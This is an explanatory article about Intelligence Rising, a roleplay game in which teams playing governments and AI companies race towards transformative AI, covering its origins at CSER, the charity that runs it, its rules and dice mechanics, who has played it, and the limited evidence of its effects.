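# Intelligence Rising: the AI futures roleplay game and the charity that runs it

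## What Intelligence Rising is, where it came from and who runs it

Intelligence Rising is a roleplay game about the future of artificial intelligence. Teams play governments and technology companies, typically the United States, China and two large firms. They compete and negotiate over AI systems that grow more powerful as the game goes on. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing it in 2017 and 2018, and a British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay (TSR), has run it since 2022. The designers intended it for people who make decisions about AI or soon will: officials, company staff, policy researchers, and students heading for those jobs.

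A standard session takes about four hours and is for four to twelve people, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a description of the game by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge research centre where it was developed. Players act as elected leaders, chief executives and their advisers, and try to behave as those people plausibly would. Each round represents two years, and a game usually covers ten to fourteen years. A facilitator decides the outcome of each action the players attempt, such as a government team trying to nationalise a company, and narrates how the world responds.

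Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) give the game two purposes in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, a study in which three facilitators look back on 43 games. One is to explore which AI futures are plausible. The other is to raise awareness of the catastrophic and existential risks of advanced AI, the latter being those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. These aims conflict slightly, because someone exploring the future hopes the game will surprise its designers, while someone raising awareness already knows roughly what players should learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues class the game as primarily educational, but think it is also useful for exploration because players can attempt almost anything. CSER is blunter about the teaching aim and wants very advanced AI, and its risks, to "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students.

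Intelligence Rising is what wargamers call a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based simulation, usually a few hours long, in which players make decisions in assigned roles. A simpler format, the decision game, gives participants a prompt and some questions, takes an hour or two, and usually ends without anyone's choices having had consequences. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week, needs note-takers and a separate group of adjudicators, and may take a year to plan. A tabletop exercise is much less detailed than a full-scale wargame, but one facilitator can often run it alone.

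The game builds towards what its designers call radically transformative AI (RTAI), meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone coined the term, and they use "transformative AI" for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. RTAI is defined by its effects, so in the game a comprehensive set of AI services could qualify as well as a single humanlike machine.

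### Why roleplay

Wargames go back to eighteenth-century Prussia, and businesses, medical schools and political scientists have since borrowed the method. Its appeal for AI comes partly from the weaknesses of the alternatives, which Avin (2024) reviews in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*. Novels and films have to entertain, and they often give AI a robot body. Experts writing from within one discipline argue well but tend to predict badly. Surveys record what experts believe but not why, and the respondents could all be wrong in the same way. Past trends are a limited guide to an emerging technology. Most of these methods also leave the audience passive. According to the chapter's introductory note, Avin's interest in high-quality roleplay led directly to Intelligence Rising.

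When does roleplay suit a problem? Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, take their answer from two earlier writers. Parson recommends it where the stakes justify a large investment in understanding decisions but the complexity defeats standard ways of making them, and sets three conditions:

- The key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
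- The choices open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known.
- Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

Armstrong, who compared forecasting techniques, adds that large changes should be in prospect and that the decision-makers should be in conflict.

AI development fits this list well. Whether a company can risk delaying a product for safety testing depends on what its rivals will do, which depends on what those rivals expect their governments to allow. The condition about large changes matters because when little is going to change, a forecaster can extrapolate from history and doesn't need a roleplay game. Avin and colleagues think conflict pushes players to make inventive moves, which lead to the unlikely but important scenarios that other methods miss.

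Some experimental evidence supports this. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices alike did very poorly when simply told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. When participants instead took on the protagonists' roles and interacted with one another, their group decisions predicted the real ones much more accurately. The proposed explanation is that nobody, however expert, can work out in their head how several people with divergent goals will respond to each other.

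This is good evidence for acting out a conflict rather than only thinking about it, but it does not make Intelligence Rising a forecasting tool. The researchers could score their participants against decisions that real people had made, but no such decisions exist yet for a game set in the 2030s. The game also depends on the facilitator's judgement about what future technology can do, which could be wrong even if the players portrayed their governments perfectly. The research does seem to support a more modest claim for the game, that interaction turns up moves and countermoves that someone working alone would probably overlook.

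Taking a role also distorts people's judgement. Cyert, March and Starbuck found that subjects given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they played, and Babcock and colleagues found that role-players interpreted the same briefing differently depending on their side. Avin and colleagues conclude that roleplay benefits from larger and more diverse groups. The bias is arguably useful in a teaching game, since players who feel the pull of a company's interests learn something about companies, but it makes the results less reliable as predictions.

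### From a three-person exercise to a structured game

The first version dates from July 2017, when Shahar Avin of CSER was visiting the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and played through an AI future with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who worked there. According to CSER, that first game "did not end well".

Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the exercise at CSER as a freeform game, in which players chose their own roles and could attempt whatever they liked. By early 2020 the project had held over 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. In one Cambridge game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in that game, unemployment was 17.1%, a universal basic income helped keep most people content, China was preparing a small city on Mars, and the press was reporting that somebody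 had built artificial general intelligence. Sources in the story put their confidence in its safety at anything from 25% to 75%.

Most players wanted to play again. But these games all differed, and Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns across them. The outcomes also depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works. Fixing both problems required a more structured game.

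In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, awarded Avin $40,000 to scale up scenario roleplay and improve the pipeline of new researchers. The grant was to pay for a research assistant and other research expenses. The reasons the fund gave in its announcement, *April 2019* (2019), were more about Avin than the game. It thought well of Avin's earlier work, and several people it trusted had recommended the grant. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the fund was the first backer of their research and that later funding came from a donation by Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher.

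The structured game came out of a five-day design sprint at FHI in late summer 2019, where Eran Dror and Anders Sandberg joined the three developers. They settled on four teams (two states and two companies) and wrote rules for turns, resources and technological progress. CSER reports that codifying the game made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people participate fully, and reduced the expertise facilitators needed. On an early project website, the team asked for test players and offered to match people with similar levels of knowledge.

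A second sprint followed at FHI in February 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic then began, and by April the team was testing an online version that ran mainly on Google Slides and the chat platform Discord. This version had a simpler model of technological progress and formal conditions for winning and losing. Its core rules did not change significantly between September 2020 and July 2024, the period covered by the 43 games in the facilitator study.

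In-person games resumed in 2022, with players using laptops or phones to access the digital materials. Facilitators noticed that players in the same room were less distracted by email and tended to come up with more creative actions. Facilitators also found the games easier to follow when the bargaining was not scattered across video chats and private messages.

The designers made another significant change in 2023, adding a "policy tree" mechanic that reflects advances in research on how to govern the most capable AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out games that used it, so their findings concern the game before this change. The freeform game has continued alongside these changes. CSER counts five versions: the online game, the tabletop game, an educational board game, a freeform game for large groups, and another for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

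### Technology Strategy Roleplay

For its first five years the game was a research project that CSER ran with eight collaborators, some of them volunteers. TSR took over running the game when it registered as a charity on 7 November 2022, and acquired the intellectual property later. According to its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* for the period to April 2024, nine original collaborators transferred their rights in the game to the charity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues date the transfer to 2024.

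TSR has three trustees. Avin chairs the board and led the charity's overall strategy in that first period. The other two are Jessica Bland, who also worked at CSER, and Peter Glenday, who worked at the School of International Futures, a foresight organisation. The trustees are unpaid, but Avin may take a fee for facilitating games. Sanjana Kashyap became chief operating officer in June 2023 and took charge of programme management, staffing policy and reporting. The charity was also moving from volunteer to largely paid work, and by spring 2024 it had at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training.

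The mission is to use roleplay to give decision-makers in governments, technology firms and other relevant groups a deeper understanding of what their choices about transformative AI could lead to. TSR's formal charitable purposes are wider and commit it to educating the public, especially current and future decision-makers, and to promoting research and publishing the useful results. Publication matters more for TSR than it might for another charity, because a closed workshop for a dozen people at an AI company does not obviously benefit the public. TSR's case for public benefit is partly that it trains people whose decisions affect everyone and partly that it shares the lessons more widely.

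The charity is small, though its income has grown:

| Period | Income | Spending | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months to 5 April 2024 | £231,685 | £192,548 | £39,137 |
| Year to 5 April 2025 | £306,497 | £220,105 | £86,392 |

Donations provided nearly all of TSR's income in the first period. They came to £222,940, while charitable activities, the heading that covers running the game for clients, brought in £8,745, or less than 4% of income. However, £149,988 of the donations were for a film project and not for the charity's own running costs. Without that sum, the game earned about 11% of income. TSR still depended on very few people. One individual gave £50,000 in March 2023, and that gift, together with about £13,000 in Gift Aid (a British tax relief on donations), made up roughly three-quarters of the income outside the film project.

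The trustees made financial self-sufficiency one of their objectives for the following year. Income rose, but the totals in the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* entry do not separate donations from fees, so the increase could reflect more paying clients or more generous donors. The charity looks less precarious than it did. Its policy is to hold unrestricted reserves worth three to six months of spending. The two surpluses together would cover nearly seven months at the 2024–25 rate, provided that donors have not earmarked the money for something else.

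TSR also relies on Modeling Cooperation, a small outside team of engineers and researchers, to build the web application that the workshops now run on. The application automates part of the facilitator's job and makes new facilitators easier to train. The team's recent fundraising appeal, *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance*, describes plans to let facilitators create new teams mid-game and to improve how policies affect the game world. The work costs about $90,000 a year. The team was seeking $26,000 in donations, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker, had agreed to match, and the combined sum would last seven months. Modeling Cooperation warned that if the appeal failed, the workshops would lose development support for their main software.

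## How a game is played, from the first turn to the final dice roll

A standard game has one American company and one Chinese company. Each of the four teams usually has two or three players. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that introduces the game to new players, uses Alphabet and Tencent as the companies. Facilitators have also used Microsoft and Baidu, and a newer game might feature OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. A large group can add another company.

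The game normally has no team for the European Union, universities or the public. Facilitators tried other actors in the early freeform games and found that most had little to do. A team that could neither build advanced AI nor govern the companies building it rarely changed the outcome. Four teams therefore seem enough for a game about a race to RTAI, but players learn little about how the race looks to everyone else. Avin and colleagues list this focus on the powerful as a limitation.

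A session lasts four hours. The slides allow for four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each, so play takes two to three hours, and introductions and discussion take up the rest. Each round covers two game years, so four to six rounds cover eight to twelve years. The fourteen-year games that CSER mentions must therefore have a seventh round.

### What happens in a turn

At the start of a turn, the players on each team agree on a strategy and then bargain with the other teams, offering money, research, political support or promises of restraint. At the end of this phase, each team must settle its policy actions and research allocation. In the first round, the players have about ten minutes for all of this.

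A policy action is a move that the team describes in its own words, such as a treaty, a law, a recruitment drive or a naval blockade. Each team gets only two per turn, so it has to choose which issues to act on. A US team that uses one action on visas for AI researchers and the other on getting its president re-elected can't also act on disinformation that turn, even if the team is worried about it.

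At least one of the two actions must be public. The team can keep the other one secret, and it can also hide its research.

All teams commit to their moves before they know what the others have chosen, so a company that has promised to pause its research cannot wait to see whether its rival pauses too. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, settling secret ones privately with the team concerned. They then tell the whole group what has happened in the world over the past two years, and the next turn starts from that point.

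### Powers and dice

Each team has a score for each of four resources. Hard power is military force. Soft power covers shaping public opinion, attracting talent, influencing events and getting legislation passed. Cyber power lets a team hack others or defend itself. Budget is money, which a team can use to hire people or build up its other powers. The facilitator uses these scores to help decide whether an action succeeds, and the results raise or lower the scores.

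To resolve an action, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success, so a single die succeeds a third of the time. If an action needs only one success, it has a 56% chance with two dice, 70% with three and 80% with four. In that case, each extra die helps less than the one before, and even a strong team can fail at something it badly needs.

Some actions also meet resistance. If the US government tries to nationalise a technology company, the facilitator may ask for an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or the government may have to beat the company in a contest of soft power, which represents a legal challenge. Two teams can pool their cyber power against an expected attack, but a lucky roll may still let the attackers through.

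### Research and the technology tree

Each team also has a research capacity, which the slides call "AI talent". It covers researchers, data and computing power, although the designers later added a separate mechanism for computing power at a participant's request. Every turn, a team must assign all of its capacity either to basic research or to developing products and capabilities.

The cards in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* illustrate the choice. A team gains a point of talent for developing a general language model, which is basic research; a point of budget for prompt continuation, a product based on language models; and a point of soft power for automated propaganda, a capability. These gains help a team make further progress, so a team that gets ahead early has more resources to use in the next round.

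The technology tree shows which advances must come before others. One of its two lanes covers language and "world-modelling", an AI system's ability to represent how the world works. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Along the way, teams can unlock capabilities such as autonomous weapons and automated discovery of software vulnerabilities.

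There are four levels, and basic research at the fourth leads to two kinds of RTAI, either of which can win the game. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler, in which many specialised systems together provide what a general intelligence could.

The tree also contains safety technologies, which draw on the same research capacity as everything else. Players can therefore see which products or breakthroughs their company gives up to research safety. Companies sometimes share the burden by coordinating their safety research or persuading a government to help.

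Keeping a breakthrough secret may not preserve a lead for long, because the facilitator can introduce it as an independent discovery by somebody outside the game. Once a team publishes basic research, others can build on it.

The designers made progress along the tree faster than their own median forecasts at the time, so that players would consider that AI might advance sooner than they expected. Avin and colleagues also doubted that anyone could realistically play the politics of 2050 or 2100, and thought a shorter timeline would be more dramatic. They argued that if transformation might come within decades, decision-makers needed to prepare for it. The drawback is that the game assumes rapid progress from the start, and the facilitators told players this in every debrief.

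### Concerns, stability and elections

New applications bring predefined harms, which the game calls concerns. To reduce a concern, a player has to spend an action on it. The designers intended companies to race ahead and create problems for governments to deal with, unless the governments regulate early or invest in foresight. A government team can easily spend the whole game dealing with problems left over from the previous turn.

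Global stability starts at 7 out of 10, and unresolved concerns and hostile acts between the US and China lower it. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. If it reaches zero, everybody loses.

The US team also faces a presidential election every two turns, or four game years. A dice roll decides the result, but the facilitator takes into account the state of the economy, civil unrest and any foreign interference. If the presidency changes party, the same players have to portray the new president, who may well disown the agreements they have just negotiated.

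### Winning, losing and breaking treaties

A team can win in two ways. The first is to hold a three-point lead in hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget for a full turn, which gives the other teams one more round to catch up or attack. The second is to develop AGI or comprehensive AI services safely.

All teams lose if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures. A team that is falling behind therefore has to choose between letting a rival win, which it may still prefer to a catastrophe, and attacking the leader, which could make a catastrophe more likely.

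Treaties are an obvious solution, so some games include a rule for testing them. After the teams sign an agreement on AI, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to defect. Cheating is easier if the negotiators put little work into verification. This gives players a reason to argue about inspections as well as principles, but they may not have time for both if they begin negotiating in the last round.

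### The safety check

When a team is ready to deploy RTAI, the facilitator almost always asks explicitly whether it would rather wait. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. Earlier safety research affects the outcome, and teams approaching RTAI often rush to complete the safety technologies they have neglected. But the outcome usually still depends on the roll, even if the teams have kept to a careful treaty and believe their system is very safe.

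If several teams reach RTAI on the final turn, each makes its own safety check, and a single failure means a bad ending for all of them.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that each system has a 0.7 probability of being safe, and that the rolls are independent. The probability that every system is safe is 0.7 multiplied by itself once for each team that deploys:

| Teams deploying RTAI | Calculation | Chance that all systems are safe |
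|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 70% |
| Two | 0.7 × 0.7 | 49% |
| Three | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 34% |

If three teams deployed, each system would need to be about 89% safe to bring the overall chance of a safe outcome back up to 70%. One careful team can't achieve this alone, because even if its system were certain to be safe, two rival systems that were each 70% safe would reduce the overall chance to 49%.

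The calculation also shows why a team might deploy anyway. Suppose Tencent is about to deploy and Alphabet must decide whether to do the same. If Alphabet holds back, the chance of a safe outcome is 70%, but Tencent wins. Deploying as well lowers that chance to 49%, but Alphabet might share the win. A player who cares mainly about winning could be tempted to deploy, although doing so is clearly worse for the world.

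This result depends heavily on the assumption that the dice rolls are independent. Real companies might use the same safety methods, in which case their systems could all fail or all succeed together. In the extreme case, where one hidden flaw would affect every system equally, the chance would stay at 70% however many teams deployed. Separate dice rolls may therefore overstate the danger of additional developers whose systems are very similar. They seem a better model of developers who work in secret and solve their safety problems separately.

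### One possible game

The game below is a composite. Its main actions come from examples that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, sometimes with one company substituted for another, but their order, the dice results and most of the stability scores are invented. The teams are the US, China, Alphabet and Tencent.

**Turn 1.** Everyone wants more research capacity. Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa, the US offers more visas to AI researchers, and Tencent recruits through its popular video games. China publicly invests in chip manufacturing and uses its secret action to try to infiltrate Alphabet's network. The dice roll succeeds, so the facilitator privately tells the Chinese players what Alphabet is working on. Stability stays at 7.

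In turn 2, both companies develop products from their language research, which increase their budgets and raise concerns about misinformation and data governance. The US team spends one action on misinformation and the other asking Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons. The Alphabet players argue about this, then agree to do the research secretly in return for government resources. Stability falls to 5. In the election that follows, the presidency changes party and the new president drops much of the old strategy.

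**Turn 3.** Alphabet is now automating jobs on a large scale, while the US team is still working on data governance. China blockades Taiwan's semiconductor exports, which slows research at the US-based teams. The US retaliates. The facilitator rules that the two sides avoid a wider war, but stability drops to 3.

**Turn 4.** The governments are now alarmed enough to negotiate a treaty that bans frontier research until the known safety work is complete. Both companies support it, but nobody has had time to design serious inspections. When the facilitator asks for secret decisions, Alphabet chooses to break the treaty. China uses its second action to nationalise Tencent, which gives it a large advantage in cyber power. The US tries to nationalise Alphabet but fails the extra dice roll that represents opposition in Congress. The president survives the second election.

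In turn 5, China still has access to Alphabet's network and discovers that the company is close to RTAI. Together with Tencent, it launches a cyber operation to steal the technology. The US and Alphabet form a public-private partnership and pool their defences, but the attack succeeds. Both blocs can now deploy RTAI. They put their remaining research capacity into missing safety technologies, and the facilitator asks each of them whether it wants to wait, but neither does. Alphabet's system passes its safety check and China's fails, so everybody loses.

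Alphabet's late safety work may have made its own system safer, but it did nothing about the stolen copy. Better cyber defences in turn 1 or proper inspections in turn 4 might have improved safety more than another research project in turn 5.

After the freeform games that Avin and colleagues describe, the facilitator uses the debrief to reveal whatever stayed hidden during play, and the players assess how well they pursued their roles' goals. The players also say which developments surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with. These disagreements are useful to the facilitator, who may have misunderstood something that a player knows well.

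### What the facilitator decides

The written rules give the game its structure, but they leave a great deal to the person running it:

| Part of the game | Set by the rules | Left to the facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Policy actions | Two per team each turn, at least one public | How difficult an action is and what follows from it |
| Research | The order of advances and the effect of each card | Independent discoveries and the effects of unusual actions |
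| US elections | A dice roll every two turns | How much unrest, the economy or interference affects the odds |
| Treaties | A secret choice to comply or defect, in games that use this rule | How easy defection is |
| RTAI | A separate safety check for each team that deploys | How safe the system is before the roll |

Players can also do things the rules don't cover, such as inventing a product that isn't on any card or founding a new international organisation. The facilitator then has to decide what the new product or organisation can do. This takes some knowledge of AI research, business strategy and great-power relations, and there is no time to look anything up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult.

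Facilitators have differed over how to handle nationalisation and how to determine how safe an advanced system is, though they share their experiences afterwards. These differences can affect who wins. A company that has spent years building its reputation has a good chance of staying independent if the facilitator treats nationalisation as a contest of soft power, but that reputation may count for much less if nationalisation depends on a roll for opposition in Congress.

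### How the format has changed

The structured version that Avin and colleagues described from 2019 was more elaborate in some respects, with eight named roles: a president and a defence chief for each country, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for each company. Players received sheets describing their character and organisation. Splitting organisations this way allowed alliances across teams, such as one between the two companies' heads of research.

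In that version, teams rolled one die for each unit of talent they assigned to a research project. The technology tree was larger, and many players found the number of options overwhelming. Some chose at random or took the first project that looked good enough, while others aimed for one distant technology and ignored the rest. The designers suspected that real decision-makers might have the same trouble if AI progress sped up, but they still reduced the tree to two lanes for the online version.

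The 2019 game also tracked "world chaos", a general measure of instability that included the possibility that AI hype would distract governments from inequality or climate change. The online version added specific concerns, which give players something more definite to act on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not explain how the policy tree introduced in 2023 works during a game.

The creators still prefer to run the game in person, where players pay more attention. They attribute the more creative actions to debate among teammates, which was hard to recreate over video. But they did not find that the format directly changed the stories that emerged.

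Making the game shorter has proved harder than putting it online. An abbreviated game still takes about three hours, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that after much effort to shorten it further, "it just doesn't work". This may be because teams need several turns to climb four levels of technology, and an election comes only every second turn. A two-hour session would fit perhaps three rounds after the facilitator had explained the rules. The composite game above would then have ended with the blockade of Taiwan, before anyone had signed a treaty or had to decide whether to deploy.

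## Who has played it, and what the sessions have achieved

Students and trainees account for more of the game's recorded sessions than any other kind of player. The fullest record is the list of 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024, which came to almost 200 hours of play. University courses, student groups and other training programmes hosted 19 of these games, while AI companies hosted four:

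| Host | Games | Paid for |
|---|---|---|
| University courses | 7 | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 | 4 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 | 4 |
| Student groups | 6 | 3 |
| Conferences | 5 | 1 |
| AI companies | 4 | 2 |
| Academic groups | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance companies | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **22** |

Existing groups arranged 38 of the games for their own members, usually with 8 to 12 players and never more than 20. The five conference games had 20 to 60 players each, who did not know one another beforehand. On these figures, roughly 400 to 750 people played, or slightly fewer if some played more than once.

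Clients became more willing to pay over time. They paid for 11 of the 28 games held before 2023 and 11 of the 15 held after that. TSR's registration and the release of ChatGPT both fell in November 2022, so the change could reflect better organisation, greater public interest in AI, or both. (The study's text gives 22 paid and 17 free sessions for the 38 existing groups, which is one too many. Its appendix suggests why: one of the 22 paid games was at an American conference.)

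New clients tended to come from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk, because they mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. All five conferences belonged to the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Twenty-one of the games were for clients in the UK, seven in the US, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were fully remote.

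Many players also knew the subject well. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. A further 14 games had at least a couple of players from one of these groups, so at most four games had no one with expert knowledge. This expertise probably made the players' moves more realistic, but it also means the facilitators have rarely run the game for people with no connection to AI.

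None of the 43 games in the study is listed as having a government host, but Technology Strategy Roleplay lists government AI policy and foresight teams among its main types of client. Both could be right, because the study left out games that used the newer policy tree, covered only three facilitators, and described three hosts only as "other", one of which could be a government team. TSR does not name any government client. A "government team" might mean a minister's senior advisers or a few junior officials on a training day, and those sessions would differ greatly in importance.

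The AI companies are also anonymous. CSER mentions "leading AI laboratories" and several yearly intakes of AI PhD students but identifies neither. The four company games took place between May 2021 and May 2023, two of them for British clients, one for an American client and one remotely. The published record does not show whether the players were executives who decide when to release a model or other staff.

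### TSR's own count

TSR recorded 19 games in its first 18 months, from November 2022 to April 2024, for 11 clients and about 150 participants. It estimated the number of participants by multiplying the 19 games by an assumed average of eight players, which gives 152.

These 19 games overlap with the 43. Fourteen of the games in the facilitator study fall within the same period, and if TSR recorded all of them, its figures add only five, for a total of 48. That fits the charity's own estimate of about 50 games overall. The 30 or so earlier events that Avin and colleagues counted bring the project to around 80 sessions by mid-2024.

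The figure of 150 participants could be too low. Three of the 14 overlapping games were at conferences, and the smallest conference game had 20 players. If those three are among TSR's 19 and the other 16 averaged eight players, the total would be at least 188. TSR calls its estimate conservative.

Some of these sessions departed from the standard format. With one academic partner, TSR spread a single game over three meetings and added a seminar to give students more time to learn. New facilitators also ran practice games in the UK and the EU to try out multilingual versions.

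The sessions have continued since then. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, written after August 2025, describes a game in Paris played by 12 academics, AI researchers and former government officials. Gruetzemacher moderated the game, which ended in human extinction. This is the clearest public example of people with government experience playing the game, though they had already left their posts.

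In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration. He wanted them to see that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination between rivals, and he presented this as a matter of national security. There is no public sign that such a session has taken place.

### The high-stakes games and the film

TSR's most ambitious project was a series of three "high-stakes games", run with a partner it describes only as a leading AI consultancy. The aim was to bring together influential people from industry, government and civil society. TSR helped design and adjudicate the games. The partners had held two by the charity's June 2024 report and had scheduled the last for that July. A publication covering several countries was supposed to follow, tentatively by the end of 2024, but it is unclear whether it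 came out.

The project also included a documentary. In October 2023 TSR passed £150,000 to a production company, Nice Light Ltd, from donations that three philanthropic organisations had earmarked for it. TSR pledged up to £50,000 more if the film reached agreed milestones. The first payment was over three-quarters of TSR's spending in its first 18 months. All its other work, including the ordinary games, cost about £42,500, or roughly £2,200 for each recorded game. That is a low cost per game, but volunteers still did some of the work.

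The film *Intelligence Rising*, directed by Elena Andreicheva, had its world premiere in March 2026 at the Copenhagen documentary festival CPH:DOX. Festivals in Munich and London showed it over the next three months. Autlook, the film's sales agent, credits Nice Light as the production company.

The players on screen are far more prominent than those in a typical session. The cast list from SXSW London includes Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who commanded US forces in Afghanistan; Patrick Sanders, a former head of the British Army; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They join Marc Warner, who founded the British AI company Faculty, in a game that looks about a decade ahead. According to DOK.fest München, the game includes pandemics, drone warfare, mass unemployment and the arrival of AGI.

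It is hard to establish how much of this game is TSR's work. The British Council attributes the design to Warner in its database of British films and does not mention the charity. Faculty may well be the unnamed consultancy, since it fits the description and Warner is at the centre of the film, but TSR has not confirmed this. The filmed version also gives Europe its own representatives, which the standard game does not. It therefore seems safer to treat the filmed version as a game related to the workshop one than as an ordinary session with famous players.

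The cameras are another reason for caution. Elena Rubashevska (2026), reviewing the film in *"Intelligence Rising": Impending AI Doom at CPH:DOX*, points out that the players always knew they were being filmed, which must have affected how they behaved. This seems a serious problem for anyone hoping to learn how leaders would act in a crisis, because a retired general may be reluctant to order a reckless attack or admit to breaking a treaty on camera. Rubashevska also found the players overwhelmingly Western and male, and thought the film offered little to viewers who already follow debates about AI.

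A documentary could reach many more people than a workshop for ten. The film-makers are raising money through the Creative Visions Foundation to show the film to decision-makers, pair public screenings with short samples of the wargame, and run full wargames in the US and elsewhere. They would like every government to play a version of the game. These are still plans, and the film-makers give no figures for audiences reached or officials recruited.

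### Changes in players' beliefs

The facilitators believe the game can change players' minds substantially, which they had not expected when they began. In their experience, playing through a plausible route from the present to a radically different future made it acceptable to discuss ideas that might sound too speculative in a professional meeting. Players also became more humble about planning after other teams ruined their strategies. Many came to appreciate how much cybersecurity and computing power matter. Playing an unfamiliar role also helped them understand why a company or government might behave badly without anyone in it meaning harm.

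Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions they formed during the games and just afterwards. The facilitators designed the game and want it to work, and players who have just spent four hours with them may want to be polite. The facilitators also noticed that players worried about privacy, disinformation and bias in the early turns and about catastrophe later on. The technology tree introduces the most dangerous systems late in the game, so players would have to discuss catastrophe then whether or not they had come to think it more likely in reality.

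However, many players resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators consider this plausible and cite the East India Company as a precedent. The players' resistance is modest evidence that people don't simply absorb whatever they are shown in the game.

Several players in an early online game published their reflections. One, on the US team, had spent most of the game building an international agreement on AI safety, then agreed to ignore Alphabet breaking it. The agreement collapsed within about ten minutes. The player found it unnerving to have given up on cooperation so easily for a small chance of winning, and wrote that they had never before had a gut feeling for how such a mistake could happen.

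That is very close to what the facilitators want. In Paris, Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The American player's regret also seems more valuable than a general statement that AI is risky, because the player already believed in cooperation and discovered that they would abandon it under pressure.

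But the same player thought the rules were partly responsible. The game had no way for all the teams to win together. The player suspected that the sensible course was to stop caring who won, but held back because it would have spoiled a competitive game. They also admitted to switching between playing a realistic American administration and an altruist who had somehow got into government. It is hard to know how much anyone can learn about real governments from a betrayal under these conditions.

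The other players drew different lessons. The one playing China, who had played before, concluded that an opportunistic government can take advantage of a well-meaning and open one, but thought real Chinese officials would have been less calculating. The Alphabet player's lesson was about the rules of the game. They mainly regretted doing the forbidden research openly, which they did partly because they had not understood how secret actions worked. All of these people liked the game enough to write about it, so their accounts can show what an engaged player might learn but not how often that happens.

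A proper evaluation has been promised for years, but none seems to have been published. CSER describes a method that combines surveys before and after each game, observation during play and the facilitator's own assessment, and it promised publications "shortly". TSR said in 2024 that it was preparing a paper on whether the game changes players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. In February 2025 the facilitators still described the research as under way. Because TSR runs the game, its paper would not be fully independent.

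When the study appears, it may still leave some important questions open. If players become more worried about AI between the two surveys, the cause could be the roleplay or just four hours of talking about AI with an expert. Distinguishing the two would require a comparison group that attended a lecture or discussion of the same length. Another survey some months later would show whether the change lasted. People at an effective altruism conference may also arrive so concerned about AI that a survey can hardly detect an increase. The games with insurance companies would probably be a better test, but there have been only two.

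### Changes in real decisions

In their public accounts of the game, TSR, CSER and the facilitators don't identify any law, company policy or release decision that somebody changed after playing.

This doesn't show that the game has had no influence. Workshops for companies are private, and an executive who argued for stronger security after losing a game to a cyberattack might never mention where the idea came from. But confidentiality doesn't fully explain the lack of public evidence, because TSR could ask former players six months after a session whether they had done anything differently because of it, and publish the answers anonymously. It does collect feedback through surveys and interviews, and in 2024 it planned to bring in outside experts to help evaluate its impact.

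The game may have had more effect on careers than on policy, since so many of its players were students and trainees. A student who chose to work on AI governance after playing could eventually have a large influence. Neither TSR nor the facilitators report how many players have made that choice, and many of the students were already heading for such jobs.

There is better evidence that senior officials take the general method seriously. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a scenario-planning process in 2022 to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room. They tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and gamed out how a race between the two countries might develop under different conditions.

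The White House exercise is close to what Intelligence Rising does, and it suggests that a government can find such an exercise worth the time of very busy people. But TIME does not report any connection between the two, so TSR can't claim the exercise as one of its own results. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the scenarios ended.

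## What facilitators learned from 43 games, and how far the findings can be trusted

The best evidence of how the game tends to unfold comes from the three people who ran it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recur in the game, and how running it had changed the facilitators' views. Avin had facilitated 20 of the 43 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together.

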